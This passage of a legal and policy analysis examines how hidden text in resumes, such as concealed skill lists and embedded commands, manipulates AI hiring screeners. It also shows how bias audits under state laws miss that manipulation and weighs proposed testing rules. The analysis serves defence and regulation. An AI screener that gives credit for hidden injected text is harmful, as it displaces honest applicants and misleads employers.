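Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The prohibition covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and bars employers from using zip codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Hidden text matters under this law only if the screener's response to it disadvantages a protected group.

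New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. The rules cover automated hiring tools and apply to employers regardless of what the federal government does about its own disparate impact cases.

California has two sets of rules. One is its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, which apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Under these regulations, whether an employer tested for bias, how good the testing was, and what it found are all relevant in a discrimination case. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years. These records could help an applicant who suspects that hidden text affected a ranking, but only if they include the original files and she has a legal claim that entitles her to see them.

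The second set comes from the state's privacy regulator and covers businesses large enough to fall under California's consumer privacy law. From January 1, 2027, employers using automated technology to fully or substantially replace human judgement in hiring must give notice, explain the technology on request and, in some cases, let applicants opt out. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the overall requirements for employers as increasingly complex.

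One exception to the opt-out comes close to a rule about manipulation. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A screener that advances applicants because of a hidden sentence arguably does not work for that purpose. But the employer would lose only the exception. It could keep using the screener if it offered an opt-out or qualified for a different exception, such as the one for employers that let applicants appeal to a person.

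### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. The governor signed the replacement on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, risk management programme and impact assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Employers would most naturally have considered manipulation as part of the risk management programme.

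The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead focuses on informing applicants and letting them seek review. It covers technology that materially influences a hiring decision, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. Employers must give notice before using it. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, they must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the available primary evidence and must not simply accept the software's output.

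The law does not cover a system that only summarises resumes for a recruiter, without producing a score or an inference that materially influences the decision, even though hidden text can distort a summary. The law also excludes activities relating to cybersecurity technologies, and an employer might argue that this covers its hidden-text detector. That argument should be weaker if the employer automatically rejects everyone the detector flags, because the flag then determines who gets an interview.

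Vendors must tell employers about a product's known limitations and risks. If a vendor's tests showed that a hidden list of skills raised applicants' scores, the vendor would probably have to disclose this. But the law does not require those tests, and a vendor that doesn't run them has less to disclose.

The law also generally voids terms in contracts between employers and vendors that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review requirements, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation.

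Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act is scheduled to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. The attorney general must write the detailed rules by the scheduled start date.

### Can the federal government override these laws?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that Colorado narrowed its law at least partly in response to such federal pressure. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Either the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress has to pass a law overriding it. As of December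 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden these hiring laws, so employers still have to comply with the ones in force.

General civil rights laws are probably harder to challenge than rules written specifically for AI. New Jersey's rules apply to any hiring practice with a disparate impact, whether a person or a program carries it out, and Title VII expressly allows states to have their own anti-discrimination laws.

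### How an easily fooled screener can pass a bias audit

A bias audit compares groups, so it misses harm that falls equally on all of them. Suppose again that 10,000 people apply for 500 interviews and 100 applicants successfully manipulate the screener. If the manipulators are spread evenly between two groups of equal size, both groups have the same interview rate and the audit finds no gap, even though 95 honest applicants have lost interviews.

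An audit can also miss manipulation that does favour one group. Under New York's rules, if a tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor compares how often each group is selected or placed in each category. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose each group has 5,000 members, all 100 manipulators belong to group A, and everyone else has an equal chance.

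| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given an interview | 5.96% | 4.04% | 0.68 |
| Scored above the median | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.98 |

The interview rates fail the four-fifths rule, but the scores look almost perfectly balanced across groups. The manipulators greatly change who ranks in the top 500 but hardly affect who ranks in the top 5,000. An employer that audits scores should therefore also compare the groups at the point where recruiters usually stop reading.

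If the auditor uses invented resumes, or the vendor has removed flagged ones, the audit shows only how the screener treats honest applicants. New York normally requires data from real use, which may include manipulated resumes, but the auditor sees only the combined result and cannot tell how much of it came from hidden text. An audit of last year's applications would also miss a trick that spread this year, or a weakness in a model that the vendor installed last month.

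Scoring a sample of resumes with and without their hidden text would separate the two effects. To compare groups, the tester also needs to know applicants' ethnicity or other sensitive details, which EU law normally protects. The EU regulation now lets vendors and employers process such data under strict safeguards when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require most of them to do so.

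### Does explaining a decision help people game it?

Colorado's law will let a rejected applicant ask for the screener's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. This information could help an honest applicant discover that the software had missed her degree, but it could also help a manipulator learn which product to target. Applicants seldom know now which product is screening them.

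This extra knowledge would make little difference to most people who hide text, because a hidden list of skills does not depend on a particular screening product. It would be more useful to a commercial service that collected explanations from hundreds of customers and compared them with the text it had hidden in each resume. The risk therefore depends more on how easily someone can combine many explanations than on what one applicant learns.

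It also depends on what the employer discloses. If an employer announces that a job requires a particular certificate, people who have it can say so, and a recruiter can check the claim. Secrecy about real requirements mostly harms qualified applicants who describe their experience in the wrong terms. Secrecy about the exact settings of a hidden-text detector is different, because an honest applicant has no use for those settings before she applies.

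An applicant whom the detector flags needs to know what it found, especially if a template added the text. A deliberate manipulator already knows what the file contains and would learn only that this employer can detect the passage, which is of some use to them. Showing applicants the flagged passage without explaining how the detector found it seems a reasonable compromise.

The laws partly allow for this distinction. California's privacy rules let businesses withhold information that would weaken their ability to resist deception or fraud. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

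Colorado protects trade secrets and also exempts disclosures that would compromise cybersecurity or fraud prevention programmes "required by law". No law specifically requires employers to look for hidden text in resumes, so they may be unable to use the second exemption for their detectors. That exemption could apply if the law required employers to guard against manipulation.

### Should the law require tests for manipulation?

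The main argument for a specific duty is that the people harmed by an easily fooled screener cannot protect themselves. Honest applicants do not choose the software, cannot inspect it and usually have no legal claim when they lose out to someone who manipulated it. Employers have more influence, but they may never notice that they interviewed the wrong people. A vendor can therefore sell a vulnerable product without losing many customers, especially while employers have no published tests for comparing products.

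A basic test would also be cheap. A vendor could take 1,000 invented resumes and make four versions of each: one with no added text, one with harmless added text, one with hidden skills and one with a hidden command. Running every version five times would take 20,000 assessments. At the 1.34 cents per resume that Zhang and colleagues paid for their more expensive detector, running the model would cost about $270. Staff time would cost much more, but the vendor could spread that cost across all its customers. Requiring tests would also remove the advantage that Colorado's law gives to vendors that avoid learning their product's limitations.

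One argument against a testing requirement is that manipulation is rare, with only about one resume in a hundred containing hidden text. Given what the auditors found in New York, regulators with limited staff may do more good by checking whether employers disclose their screening software at all. New York's experience also suggests that many employers will find a way around a testing requirement or ignore it if nobody enforces it.

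A required test could also give false reassurance. Vendors would learn to block the examples in it, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that did well against fixed attacks. Regulators would have to choose between publishing the examples, which applicants could learn from too, and keeping them secret, which would prevent outsiders from judging whether the test was any good.

A test that counts only successful manipulations could harm honest applicants. The combined defence that Mu and colleagues tested stopped many manipulations but also made the model reject many more honest candidates, and it would still count as an improvement on such a test.

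The law could instead prohibit screeners from giving credit for text that a person viewing the resume cannot see. A regulator could check compliance with a few files, and the rule would cover skills listed in hidden text as well as hidden commands. It would need an exception for legitimate accessibility text, such as image descriptions, and it would not stop visible instructions to the software. But it would address most of the manipulation found so far, with less risk to honest applicants than requiring models to be more sensitive to possible manipulation.

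If lawmakers also wanted testing, they could require it of vendors, so that thousands of small employers would not have to repeat the same work. Colorado already requires vendors to notify employers of material updates, and those updates could also trigger a new test. The vendor would report how often hidden text changed the result, how often harmless text did, and how many honest applicants its defences rejected. Employers need these figures to choose a product, but the test files could go only to the regulator.
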